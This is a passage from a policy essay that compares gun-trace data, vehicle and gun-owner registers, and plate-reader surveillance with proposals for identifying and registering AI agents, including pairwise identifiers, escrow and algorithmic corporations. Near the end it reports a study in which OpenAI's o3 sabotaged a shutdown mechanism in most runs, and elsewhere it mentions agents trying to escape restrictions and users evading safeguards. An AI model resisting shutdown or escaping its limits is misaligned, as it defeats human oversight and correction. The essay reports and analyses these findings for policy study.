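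It explains much less within the group. If every handgun had carried the same risk, 47 of the 421 shops had more crime handguns than chance would plausibly produce. They made 17.9% of the group's sales but sold 46.1% of its crime handguns, so a handgun from one of them was about four times as likely to turn up in a crime as one from the other shops:

(46.1 / 17.9) / (53.9 / 82.1) ≈ 3.9

That ratio is somewhat too high, because the researchers chose these shops for their bad figures, and the test could flag up to 21 of the 421 shops by luck. But luck would add only a modest excess, and the 47 shops had sold about 1,580 crime handguns, compared with about 610 expected under equal risk.

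More recent data from California show a similar pattern. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* found that 10% of dealers accounted for 95% of crime guns, but that the concentration was much weaker after adjusting for sales. A dealer's record also has some predictive value. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* found that handguns were more likely to become crime guns if a larger share of the guns the dealer sold the year before had become crime guns.

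Blocked sales can provide a warning sign before police recover any guns. Wintemute and colleagues found that a shop's rate of crime handguns was 43% higher for each extra percentage point of proposed sales that the state blocked because the buyer was banned from owning a gun. By that estimate, a shop with 4% of sales blocked would have nearly three times the rate of a shop with 1% (1.43³ ≈ 2.9). A dealer with many blocked sales may have done nothing wrong. Blocked sales mainly show who comes into the shop, and the study couldn't separate a dealer's conduct from the customers it attracts.

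Rates were also 43% higher for shops in cities that traced every gun they recovered. Those shops may have looked worse only because their local police traced more guns.

### New guns in old hands

ATF combines several warning signs when it decides which dealers to inspect, including many traces to one shop, frequent reports of stolen stock, and a short time-to-crime. In 1998, nearly 480 active dealers had each sold at least ten guns that police recovered within three years.

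A short time-to-crime means little without a comparison to the age of guns in general. The table breaks down ATF's comparison for 2023 by year of sale, using ATF's minimum estimates of dealers' sales. The last column shows each year's share of traced guns divided by its share of sales.

| Year of sale | Share of 20 years' sales | Share of traced guns recovered in 2023 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.2 |
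| 2013 | 6.1% | 2.5% | 0.4 |
| 2018 | 5.3% | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 7.6% | 16.4% | 2.2 |
| 2022 | 6.7% | 22.0% | 3.3 |

Guns from 2022 appeared at 3.3 times their share of sales. ATF describes them as "overrepresented by almost 328%", but 328% is the ratio of the two shares, so the excess is about 228%.

Straw purchases and similar routes explain only part of the pattern. Police had already seized some of the guns sold in 2003, and owners had lost or scrapped others. Theft matters too. In the Californian sales study, a handgun reported stolen was about nine times as likely as others to become a crime gun.

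Campaigners sometimes treat this warning sign as proof of trafficking. Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* estimates that traffickers moved more than 930,000 of the guns dealers sold between 2017 and 2023. The estimate counts every traced gun with a time-to-crime under three years as trafficked, which would include a pistol that a man bought legally and used to shoot someone himself.

### Milwaukee and Chicago

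In the late 1990s, one shop sold more than half of the guns that Milwaukee police recovered from criminals shortly after sale. On 10 May 1999, the shop stopped selling the small, cheap handguns popular with criminals, a day after a local newspaper reported that it led the country in crime guns.

Researchers then used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and checks whether the figures depart from it when the change happens. They counted crime guns that police recovered within a year of sale. The number of small, cheap handguns fell by 96%, the number of guns from the shop by 73%, and the total from all dealers by 44%.

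These figures suggest that other shops didn't replace much of the lost supply. If the shop had provided 60% of the new crime guns, a 73% fall in the number it supplied would cut the total by about 44% if other shops replaced none of them (0.60 × 0.73 ≈ 0.44). This is only a rough check because the three estimates come from separate calculations.

Chicago acted more forcefully. In November 1998, undercover police officers tried to buy guns and caught many of the dozen dealers with the most crime guns making plainly illegal sales, and the city sued. *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers on the supply* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) found that the flow of new guns to criminals then dropped abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%). Similar stings in Detroit were followed by a gradual fall, and those in Gary, Indiana, made no significant difference.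 A Johns Hopkins policy memo gives a larger drop for Chicago, 62%, but that figure covers only new guns from Illinois dealers.

The Milwaukee shop and the Chicago dealers all had unusually bad records, and such records tend to improve somewhat on their own. The comparison cities showed no change at the time of the Chicago and Detroit stings, so a national trend is an unlikely explanation, but some other local change could have contributed. The studies also counted only new guns. Criminals may have switched to older ones, so a 44% fall in new crime guns could have come with a much smaller fall in shootings, or none.

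Even so, these are among the most encouraging results for tracing. Police used the traces to choose which dozen shops to visit, although the traces alone didn't prove that any Chicago dealer had broken the law.

Federal pressure has been less steady. Hausman reported in a trade magazine that Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers promised in 2000 to intensively inspect the 1% of dealers behind most traces. In April 2025, ATF repealed an inspection policy that Everytown says had helped it close hundreds of dealers that broke the law. Everytown also describes a Mississippi shop that sold one trafficker about 23 nearly identical Glocks in five visits. Six traffickers went to prison, but the shop faced no penalty.

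### The Tiahrt amendments

The newspaper that embarrassed the Milwaukee shop would have difficulty publishing such a ranking today. In 2003 Congress adopted a budget provision from Todd Tiahrt, a Kansas Republican, that stops ATF from releasing trace data to anyone outside law enforcement. ATF still publishes totals by state, without dealers' names. Related provisions prevent ATF from requiring dealers to check their stock every year and make the FBI destroy records of approved background checks within 24 hours.

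NSSF, the gun industry's association, argues that publishing traces could expose undercover officers and witnesses. It says private investigations backed by Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, interfered with as many as 18 federal cases. The police union supports the restriction, and in 2002 Bloomberg's own police commissioner opposed releasing the data. NSSF also points out that a trace doesn't show that the dealer did anything wrong, and that police can still share the data with one another.

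Opponents reply that secrecy protects the worst shops from customers, journalists and lawsuits. In a 2012 study, Webster and co-authors re-examined the Milwaukee dealer using traces from 1996 to 2006, according to ScienceBlog. The number of new crime guns from the shop roughly tripled after the 2003 amendment. Webster thought the shop's own practices were responsible, and noted that ATF's action led the dealer to surrender his licence in 2006.

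The timing is consistent with the amendment causing the rise, but the evidence comes from one shop and one change in the law. ATF never lost access to the traces, so if the amendment did cause the rise, it presumably did so by removing publicity or the threat of stock checks, and the study can't show which.

The safety argument is strong for open cases but weak for old ones. Congress could let ATF name dealers after a delay of, say, three years, and publish each dealer's sales alongside its traces so that large shops don't look suspect just because they sell more guns.

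After the Milwaukee dealer gave up its licence, a former co-owner's son opened a shop at the same address under a new licence, which gave the shop a clean record. In 2009 a straw purchaser bought a pistol there for a teenager who used it to shoot two police officers. A jury later ordered the shop to pay the officers nearly $6 million.

### Who is the dealer for an AI agent?

Four kinds of company could play the dealer's part, and each sees something different.

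| Company | What it can see | What it can do | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its hosted models, and the paying account | Refuse a request or close the account | People who run open-weight models |
| Hosting company | Who rents a server, but often not what for | Shut the server down | People with their own computers |
| Agent platform | The customer's instructions and the agent's actions | Screen customers and cap spending | People who build their own agents |
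| Payment firm | Amounts, recipients and disputes | Decline or delay a payment | Agents that use cryptocurrency, or do harm without paying |

The provider of a hosted model has more power than a gun maker, which loses control of a pistol once it ships. The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can stop serving a customer at any moment. But counting misuse by provider may reveal little, because if three companies supply most agents, they will also supply most of the misused ones. There are more platforms that resell access to those models, and they choose their own customers, so a platform with unusually many fraudulent agents would stand out, much as the 47 Californian shops did.

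Visa and Mastercard already track disputes as a share of each merchant's transactions and penalise merchants with too many. Hadfield and colleagues suggest limiting the kinds of payments agents can make and freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They also warn that tight limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where payments are hard to reverse and users don't have to show who they are.

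### What providers report about misuse

The largest providers publish reports of misuse. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans.

These reports are useful for learning how criminals work, but they have the same weakness as raw trace counts. A provider that bans twice as many accounts as its rival may have twice as many criminals, twice as many customers, or better detection. The provider that searches least for misuse will appear safest, just as a gun shop appears safer when the local police seldom trace guns.

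Hadfield and colleagues propose a more regular report, which they call a model deployment card. Companies already publish model cards, which mostly describe tests before release. A deployment card would cover what happened after release, and a company might publish one each quarter. One part would cover use by customers, including misuse, incidents reported to police, and how often people tried to get round the model's safeguards and how often they succeeded. Another would cover use inside the company, including agents' attempts to escape their restrictions. Auditors or regulators could see details withheld from the public.

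They expect that one company's card would put pressure on others to follow, and that most of the data already exist. But the first company to publish honest figures might get the worst headlines, so regulators may have to ask all of them at once. A deeper problem is that each company would be counting its own failures. Gun dealers don't compile their own traces; police find the guns, so a careless dealer can't leave any out. A deployment card would be more reliable if it included complaints that victims had sent to an outside body. It would be more informative if it reported what share of confirmed misuse came through the worst 1% of the provider's business customers.

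### What a register would have to record

A register would need to list the companies that supplied each agent. The workshop's agent profile already lists the models and the provider, but its standard entries don't include the hosting company or the payment firm, so somebody would have to add them.

Shops and banks would also need a way to report confirmed harm to the registry, along with the agent's identifier and the type of harm. The registry could then count incidents by platform without revealing any principal's name. The totals would be informative even if most of the names were false, because the registry would still show which platform accepted each one.

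Fair comparisons require dividing counts by total activity. Suppose one platform's agents place 10 million orders, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, while a smaller platform's agents place 400,000, of which 800 are fraudulent. The smaller platform has less fraud in total but ten times the rate, with 20 fraudulent orders per 10,000 compared with 2.

Dates would make it possible to calculate how old an account was when it placed a fraudulent order, the equivalent of a gun's time-to-crime. If accounts less than a week old placed 3% of orders but 30% of the fraudulent ones, people would probably be opening accounts to steal. If the fraud came mostly from accounts several years old, stolen keys or hijacked agents would be a more likely explanation, and the platform should review its security first and its sign-up checks second. Fraudsters who learned of the test could open accounts early and wait,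 though that would slow them down.

The register should also record who owns each platform and link it to any earlier company with the same owners. Otherwise a platform with a bad record could close and reopen under a new name.

Someone has to be paid to study traces and incident reports. ATF's *Updates to Previous Recommendations* says that staff produced the agency's large study of gun trafficking on top of their normal jobs, because ATF had no funding for an office to do it. A registry that spent its whole budget on enrolling agents could collect years of incident reports before anyone noticed the pattern in them.

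Inspectors could easily copy the Chicago stings. They could try to open accounts under invented names at the ten platforms with the highest rates and count how many let an agent start spending.

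## What does identification cost in privacy?

A platform that failed such an inspection would probably start asking its customers for passports, and would then hold a large file of real names. Files like that have caused harm before. A stalker got his victim's address from a car register, an official published thousands of gun owners' details by mistake, and governments have used records for purposes that the people in them never expected. Cameras can also use number plates to track a car's movements.

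### A stalker and a motor vehicle record

In 1989 Robert Bardo, who was obsessed with the 21-year-old actress Rebecca Schaeffer, paid a private detective agency about $250 to find her home address. The agency got it from California's motor vehicle department. Bardo went to her flat in Los Angeles and shot her dead at the door.

Many states then sold such records to almost anyone. According to the Supreme Court's *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the information drivers had to provide could include a Social Security number, medical details and a photograph. Wisconsin earned about $8 million a year from sales. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *American Constitutionalism*, describe an active secondary market in which companies combined and resold the data.

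The *Driver's Privacy Protection Act*, which Congress passed in 1994, forbids motor vehicle departments and their staff to knowingly disclose personal information from their records, except for listed uses. South Carolina, which had its own process for selling records, argued that Congress couldn't tell a state how to manage them. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act, reasoning that the data were an article of commerce and that the Act regulated states as owners of databases without requiring them to regulate their own citizens.

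The Act has many exceptions. Utah Driver License Division's *Driver Privacy Protection Act Permissible Uses* lists use by any government agency carrying out its functions, and use for vehicle safety and recalls. The U.S. Code (2023) also allows disclosure to researchers, insurers and employers of commercial drivers. Licensed private investigators can get records for any purpose the Act permits. The Act would therefore have stopped Bardo's detective only if he had been honest about the purpose or someone had checked it.

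Motor vehicle departments still earn money from these exceptions. In 2019 the news site Motherboard reported that California's department took in about $50 million a year for supplying drivers' data. The department replied that it didn't sell data for marketing and that the fees covered its costs.

Each recipient also holds a copy of the data that could be exposed. In 2020 Vertafore, a company that makes software for insurers, disclosed that outsiders had accessed files on about 27.7 million Texas drivers. The company had left the files in unsecured storage, so the drivers' data was exposed even though the state's own database had not failed.

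### Lists of gun owners

In December 2012, days after the Sandy Hook school shooting, The Journal News, a newspaper in the New York suburbs, published an interactive map with the names and addresses of more than 33,000 people who held handgun permits. It had obtained the list legally through a public records request, and argued that residents wanted to know about guns in their neighbourhoods. Permit holders replied that burglars could now see where to find guns, and which homes probably had none. Some permit holders were retired police officers or people hiding from a violent former partner. The newspaper took the map down in January, after New York passed a law that let permit holders ask to keep their details private.

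Some evidence of how burglars use such a list comes from Memphis, where a newspaper put a searchable database of Tennessee permit holders online in 2008, with names, ages and postal areas. The economists Alessandro Acquisti and Catherine Tucker found that after the database became widely known, burglaries fell in areas with many permits and rose in areas with few. If the same thing happened in New York, the people most at risk of burglary weren't on the map. But a lower average burglary rate would not help a woman whose former husband used the map to find her address.

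In June 2022, California's justice department accidentally exposed the personal data of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry a concealed gun. It had launched a website meant to show only statistics, but for about twelve hours visitors could also download the underlying records, which included names, addresses and birth dates. People at 507 internet addresses downloaded the data. An outside law firm's investigation found no intent to leak it.

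### Why Congress banned a central gun register

American gun owners also fear what the government itself might do with a list. In 1978 ATF proposed that dealers report their sales every quarter to a central computer. Congress blocked the plan and cut $4.2 million from the agency's budget. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 made the ban permanent by barring ATF from issuing any rule that requires dealers to transfer their records to a government facility or that sets up "any system of registration" for guns, owners or sales.

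Gun owners who worry that registration will lead to confiscation can cite cases such as New York City's. The city began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967 and banned many semi-automatic ones in 1991. The police then wrote to more than 2,000 registered owners and told them to surrender the banned guns, disable them or take them out of the city. The owners had registered their guns when they were legal, and the register made the owners easy to find once the law changed.

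Other registers have never led to anything similar. The federal government has registered machine guns since 1934, and their lawful owners still have them. We can't tell from either example what a future Congress would do.

Besides slowing traces, the ban makes it harder for investigators to find people who keep guns illegally. When a man loses the right to own guns because of a domestic violence conviction, police in most states can't look up whether he has any. California police can, because the state keeps records of gun sales and compares them with new convictions and court orders. Its list of people who seem to have kept guns after losing the right to own them has more than 20,000 names. To an investigator, this is the best argument for a register, but a gun owner may see a government using a list of names to take guns away. Although they agree about what the list makes possible, they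 disagree about whether the law will always pick the right people to disarm.

The dispute is now about the records that ATF receives from closed dealers. Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group, and some Republicans in Congress say that an archive of more than a billion records, many with buyers' names, amounts to a register. ATF answers that the records are stored as images that its staff can't search by name. In 2016, GAO concluded that the archive was lawful but that ATF had broken Congress's restriction with a different system, which held electronic records from closed businesses. GAO also found that ATF had kept some buyers' names past its own two-year limit.

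ATF has the better case about how the archive works now, since nobody can use it to list one person's guns. The critics are right that this could change quickly, because little except the legal ban stops ATF from making the images searchable. When Canada ended its long-gun registry, it went further and destroyed the records, so a later government can't search them.

### Following a car

A register of keepers shows where people live. Plate readers can also show where they go. Flock Safety has between 90,000 and 100,000 cameras on public roads and records about 20 billion plates a month, The Record reports. The United States has about 285 million registered vehicles, so the average is

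20,000,000,000 / 285,000,000 ≈ 70 sightings per vehicle per month

Cars in cities with many cameras will have far more than that, and many rural cars will have none.

Police officers have used these systems for private ends. The police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, looked up the cars of his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times in about four months. He entered reasons such as a missing child or a drug investigation. He resigned and lost his police certification. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) mentions numerous reports of officers stalking women this way, and says more than 80 cities have cancelled plate-reader contracts or declined to renew them.

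Other searches were for official purposes that residents didn't have in mind when their town put up cameras to catch car thieves. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media found more than 4,000 searches by local and state police that appeared to be connected with immigration enforcement. Illinois had banned sharing plate data for that purpose, but a state audit later that year found that the federal border agency had access to the data.

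The same month, a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who it said had ended her own pregnancy. Sheriff Adam King said her family feared she would bleed to death and deputies wanted to get her to a hospital (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). But documents that EFF later published show that deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus and had asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

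### Do police need a warrant?

American courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to search records of where a car has been seen. A judge grants a warrant only if police have good evidence. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but courts have long held that drivers can expect little privacy on public roads.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery had asked Google which phones were near a credit union at the time. Google's records gave a phone's position about every two minutes, usually to within 20 metres. The Supreme Court held in June that getting this data was a search, even if the data covered only a short period. The Court also rejected the argument that people give up their privacy by letting Google store the data.

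On 1 October Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, applied that reasoning to license plates in *United States v. Kyle*. A deputy had searched Flock's database for Melisa Kyle's car, mainly because it had a California plate, and found more than fifty sightings in several states over a month. He later found a large quantity of methamphetamine in the car, but Hill threw out the evidence. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a law professor who says no court had previously required a warrant for any plate-reader search.

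Most judges have ruled the other way. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) notes that a California judge dismissed a suit against San Jose's cameras the day after Hill's ruling. In November, Alabama judge Bill Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. He wrote that a camera records a car only when it drives past, so the database provides snapshots rather than constant surveillance.

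The numbers partly support Lewis. Google's service recorded a phone about 720 times a day, while Flock recorded Kyle's car fewer than twice a day. A phone also goes into its owner's home and doctor's office, while a roadside camera records only the road. But according to *Chatrie*, the Fourth Amendment applies no matter how little information police obtain, and fifty sightings were enough for the deputy to question Kyle about where she had been.

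The answer may also change as companies install more cameras. In January, a federal judge upheld the use of 176 cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, because the network wasn't extensive enough to be unconstitutional (The Record, *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*). In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (E.D. Va. 2026), he agreed with an earlier warning that the balance "could conceivably tip the other way" as networks grow. That case is under appeal, as is *United States v. Sturdivant* (N.D. Ohio), in which the trial judge called the question "close and difficult". EFF and the ACLU filed a brief in the *Sturdivant* appeal last month (Crocker, 2026, *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*).

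### What an agent's trail shows

Cameras record where a car was, but the record of an agent's activity may also show what its principal wanted. Flanagan compares a record of somebody's visits to several airline websites with a record of her instructions to an agent, which were to find a cheap flight that suited a particular medical condition and got her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No airline needs to know all of that, but someone who collected enough of the agent's messages could work it out.

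How easily companies could combine their records about a person depends largely on the identifier. Suppose a woman uses her agent to book a flight, order medicine, talk to a debt adviser and look for work. If the agent always shows the same identifier, any two of the companies it deals with can combine their records about her. The airline knows her name because it has to put it on the ticket. If its customer list leaks along with the identifiers, anyone who has the other companies' logs can attach her name to them.

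With many companies, a leak somewhere becomes likely. If her agent deals with twenty of them, and each has an independent 5% chance of a leak in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With one lasting identifier, that leak could identify her in all twenty sets of records. With the pairwise identifiers that the August workshop proposed, it would identify her only in the records of the company that leaked.

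Pairwise identifiers don't help much if the agent gives every company the same email address and card number. The agent would need a separate email address and a single-use card number for each company. Chan and colleagues warn that even then, the times and details of an agent's activities could identify its user, for example if an incident report includes them.

They also worry about what companies would do with a long-running agent they could recognise. Advertisers could learn its user's tastes and feed the agent prompts that steer its purchases, and political campaigns could try something similar. Companies might rank users by their agents' records and refuse service to people whose agents merely resembled those of fraudsters. They would also have a reason to collect more data, since any detail that predicts fraud would be worth adding to the identifier.

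### Testing the safeguards on past failures

Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court’s Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* recommends retention limits, audit logs, access controls and local oversight. Designers of agent registries have several more tools. The table covers what each tool would have done in the cases above.

| Safeguard | A failure it would have stopped | A failure it would have missed |
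|---|---|---|
| A different identifier for each counterparty | The search of Kyle's movements, if every camera had seen a different plate | Schaeffer's murder, because the killer started with her name |
| No searches by name | The sale of Schaeffer's address | The Sedgwick chief's searches, because he knew the plates |
| Escrow that only a court can open | The Sedgwick chief's searches | The California leak, if the escrow holder had made the same mistake |
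| Zero-knowledge proofs | The Texas drivers' leak, if insurers could have checked facts without copying records | The New York map, because the county needed its own list |
| Quick deletion | The search of Kyle's movements | The sale of Schaeffer's address, which was current |
| Logged look-ups | None outright, though a reviewer might have caught the Sedgwick chief early | The search of Kyle's movements, which the deputy logged under vague reasons |

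A ban on searches by name would make an agent registry only slightly less useful. A shop tracing a fraud starts with an agent's identifier, so it doesn't need to look up which agents a person uses. Police could no longer search for all of a convicted fraudster's agents, but a court could allow that search as an exception.

Escrow works well against a curious official, who would have to persuade a judge. It is weaker in emergencies, because any practical scheme will let police skip the judge when a life is at risk. The Texas sheriff described his search as such a case. A judge could review each emergency request afterwards, and the registry could tell the principal about it once the danger had passed.

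A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A registry would check the woman's passport and sign a digital credential containing her name and her agent's spending limit. At the shop, the agent's software would compute a proof that it holds a credential signed by the registry with a limit of at least €900. The shop would check the proof with the registry's public key. It wouldn't learn her name or exact limit, and it couldn't match today's proof with last week's.

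This protects privacy very well, but on its own it would leave nothing to trace after a fraud. The software can fix that by adding the woman's name in encrypted form, with a second proof that the encrypted name matches the one in the credential. Only the escrow holder has the key, so neither the shop nor a thief who copies its database can read the name. The registry and the escrow holder still hold information worth stealing, so they need the strictest security.

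Deletion involves a harder trade-off between privacy and investigation. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate readings within three minutes unless they match a wanted car. Officers can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but a detective can't find out which cars were near a murder last week. For agents, different records could be kept for different lengths of time. Cardholders often have 120 days to dispute a payment, so a registry would have to keep the link between an identifier and a person for at least that long. A website has much less reason to keep a list of every page the agent opened.

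Logs expose misuse only if someone reads them. The software recorded all 228 of the Kansas chief's searches, and for four months nobody acted on them. Journalists did find the immigration searches in such logs. A registry could flag anyone who repeatedly looks up the same principal. It could also require a case number that a reviewer can check, since a word like "investigation" fits any search.

### When the government is the danger

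Most of these safeguards depend on honest courts. In a country where judges do what the security services ask, the security services can use legal process to get the records held in escrow. China already has a system of this kind for people. Since July 2025 its citizens have been able to sign in to apps with a state-issued number instead of their name. The app gets less information about them, but the police ministry, which helps run the system, can link the number to a person. A pseudonymous identifier for agents could work the same way, and the record behind it might include the questions people ask about their health, their politics or how to leave the country.

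Chan and colleagues acknowledge that overreaching governments could force companies to reveal who uses a particular system. Such governments can already demand account records from companies within their reach, so identifiers would give them less new information about those companies' users than it may seem. Identifiers would give them more about a dissident who uses a foreign service or runs an open-weight model at home, especially if local websites refused agents without a state-approved identifier.

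Requiring identifiers only for agents that businesses and governments run would protect most private life, but the man with the stolen card number would call his agent personal to avoid the rule. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers only for certain actions, such as large payments, which seems more workable. A repressive government could ignore that limit, and people would be protected from it only if no one had collected their names.

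### Proving that you are not an agent

Identification may also burden people who never use an agent. If a website demands identifiers from agents, some agents will pose as people, and the website will then ask human visitors to prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues list this friction among the drawbacks of any identity system. Chan and colleagues suggest that a service could give visitors a test and either ask those who fail for an agent ID or restrict what they can do.

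Some people will fail tests meant to show that they are human. Puzzles that require visitors to pick out traffic lights are hard for blind people, and software that detects unusual mouse movements can misclassify a screen reader as a bot. On a site with a million human visitors a day, a test that wrongly flags 1% of them would stop 10,000 people a day. Stronger proofs of personhood can require a passport or an iris scan, so a person who only wanted to read a page would have to disclose more than most of the schemes for identifying agents require of an agent.

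Flanagan mentions people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. They might fail the test for humans and then have to register the agent that helps them. A website could spare them this by asking for proof only at payment, when it already asks everyone for a card.

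## What exactly would be registered when an agent can be copied?

Anyone required to register an agent would first need to know what counts as one agent. Guns and cars seldom raise this question, because one gun or car can't become several. A pistol that police recover is the same object that left the factory.

Even so, both systems needed a rule about which part carries the identity. American law requires the serial number to be on a gun's frame or receiver, so a pistol with a new barrel keeps its number. For many years Britain's licensing agency used a points system to decide whether a rebuilt car could keep its registration. The car needed eight points, of which the chassis was worth five and the engine one. An AI agent has no obvious part that could carry its identity. Its model may be running for millions of other people at the same time, its operator can copy its memory, and it may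 switch to another company's model halfway through a job.

### One agent, seventeen copies and an outside service

*How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, opens with a fictional story set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up their home internet connection, and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the connection, and others consult a service built on an OpenAI model. Small open-weight agents examine nearby routers and exchange data with MeshBoost, an outside service that maps networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the Claude that approved the connection.

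Seventeen is a small number, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 can already direct up to 100 sub-agents. A register could list any of five things in this story.

| Unit | What it would identify | What it would leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version of Claude, which matters if every copy has the same fault | Which copy acted, and for whom |
| Running instance | The copy that approved the connection | Who sent it, unless its record links to the agent that started it |
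| Account | The customer whose account started the seventeen copies | Which copy acted, and who ran any agent that needed no account |
| Operator | The company that ran the Claudes, or MeshBoost for its own agents | Which customer the agents were working for |
| Legal entity | A person or company that a victim can sue | Which software failed, and whether any human did something wrong |

The instance numbers that Chan and colleagues propose work well for a chat, because a user starts it. But in this story another agent started each of the seventeen copies, so an instance number leads to the user only if the chain of records from the copy back to the user is unbroken. MeshBoost's agents belong to a separate chain at another company.

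A central register of instances would also be enormous. If a million households each ran one such job a day, the register would gain 18 million entries a day, or about 6.6 billion a year, roughly five times the number of dealers' records in ATF's archive. Computers could easily store that many entries, but the register would become a history of what every household had asked its agents to do, and most entries would describe programs that ended within minutes.

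It makes more sense to register the person or company operating the agent, because the operator outlasts the instances, and to require the operator to log each instance, as a van-hire company logs its drivers. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system to track an agent's genealogy, and the operator's log could record that too. Estonia's limit of one agent per person avoids some of the difficulty, but officials would still have to decide whether an agent and its copies count as one.

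An operator could get around shops' bans on an agent by merging its memory with that of an agent with a clean record, if the merged agent could use the clean agent's identifier. A register could make the merged agent inherit the bans on both, just as the surviving company in a merger takes on the debts of both companies. Outsiders can't see where an agent's memory came from, though, so the rule would be much easier to enforce if shops banned the operator.

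### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use "thin identity" to mean a link between an AI's act and a human. They argue that the law will also need "thick identity", which means telling agents apart as actors, each with its own stable and coherent goals.

They compare an agent to an employee. If a Walmart employee attacks a customer, the law can punish the employee as well as the company, which matters because the employee knew about the plan and the managers probably didn't. An agent's behaviour depends on its training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and what it encounters on the job, so even a careful owner can't predict every decision. Taking away money or computing power the agent needs for its task might change its behaviour, whether or not it feels anything.

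But the penalty has to reach the right agent. The paper uses the example of twins, Anna and Betty, in a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If both twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the blame while Betty continues to offend. A court should punish the twins separately in the first case and together in the second. With seventeen copies of an agent, it is hard to know which case applies.

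There is a little evidence about how models treat their copies. In 2025 Palisade Research, a safety organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend something like self-interest to their copies. However, the models are well out of date, and the same instructions also told them that they would never run again, which alone could explain the increase.

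### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a way to avoid counting agents. Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that people own and AIs run. It can own property, make contracts and be sued. Its human owners must disclose their identities, and a change of ownership takes effect only once it is publicly recorded.

The A-corp's private key serves the same purpose as the chassis in vehicle registration. Whatever an AI does with a valid key or token counts as the A-corp's own act, no matter how many copies took part or whose models they used. In the internet story, the first agent would hold the owner key and issue tokens with narrower powers. One copy could inspect the network settings but not change them, another could spend up to $100, and the outside service could only read the settings. After an incident, investigators could trace a token to the owner key, and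 then to the A-corp and its owner. The A-corp couldn't defend itself by arguing that a copy had exceeded its instructions.

This would work well if an agent had bought something from MeshBoost, but less well for the intrusion, because the routers accepted default passwords and didn't require a token. Investigators would have to find the household some other way, such as through its internet address, before they could use the signed records to determine which agent had approved what.

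A public register would also reduce owners' privacy. The paper compares A-corps to payment cards, which a shop can accept without learning who the cardholder is. But if anyone can look up an A-corp's owners, every shop that sees its identifier can find out who they are. The pairwise identifiers from the August workshop would protect owners' privacy better.

The paper predicts that thick identity will emerge without any official deciding which agents belong together. An AI needs computing power to do anything, and under this scheme its A-corp would hold its money and property. If the AI that holds the owner key shares it with an AI that has different goals, it may lose everything, and no court will help it. Suppose one agent has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen. The first has good reason to let the second research airport taxis before letting it spend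 anything. Some AIs will misjudge this, and their A-corps will run out of money. The surviving A-corps should be those whose agents share the same goals, so a fine would influence the whole group.

This is plausible for an A-corp with a lot of property and years of work ahead of it, but one with $200 and a single job has little to lose. An A-corp also needs to keep money to survive, and undetected fraud can supply it as well as honest work can. The human owner can also weaken the incentive by taking out the profits. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this last problem and suggest that a sensible owner might leave the AIs some of the profits, like a wage, to spend on their own goals.

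The design also gives up part of what the Walmart example was meant to show. A court could fine the company but couldn't act directly against the copy that misbehaved, because only a holder of the owner key could restrain it. As evidence that AIs respond to penalties, the paper offers an online simulation in which language models change their choices when the expected payoffs change. The simulation doesn't test whether a company of agents would stay intact for years.

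### Three levels of registration

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register with three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and offers legal protections as an incentive to join. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees money to pay claims. It also requires a Ricardian contract, a legal agreement that both people and software can read, for settling disputes.

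Experience with car insurance suggests that the bond is the most valuable part, since the victim of an uninsured driver can know who hit them and still get nothing. A bond guarantees money in advance, but only up to a limit. If an agent with a €10,000 bond cheats fifty shops out of €500 each, the bond covers 40% of the €25,000 loss.

Requiring a bond also raises the counting problem again. Few people could afford to start seventeen copies if each needed its own bond, but if all the copies shared one, an operator could increase the possible damage by starting more copies without paying more. Basing the bond on the agents' combined spending limit would avoid having to count copies.

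Werbach expects registration to support an insurance market and sustain itself without government mandates. Arbel and colleagues think a voluntary system would leave too many gaps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle could not have checked its registration beforehand, and someone buying illegal goods may prefer an anonymous agent. Britain's experience with cars supports their view, because its high coverage depends on constant enforcement.

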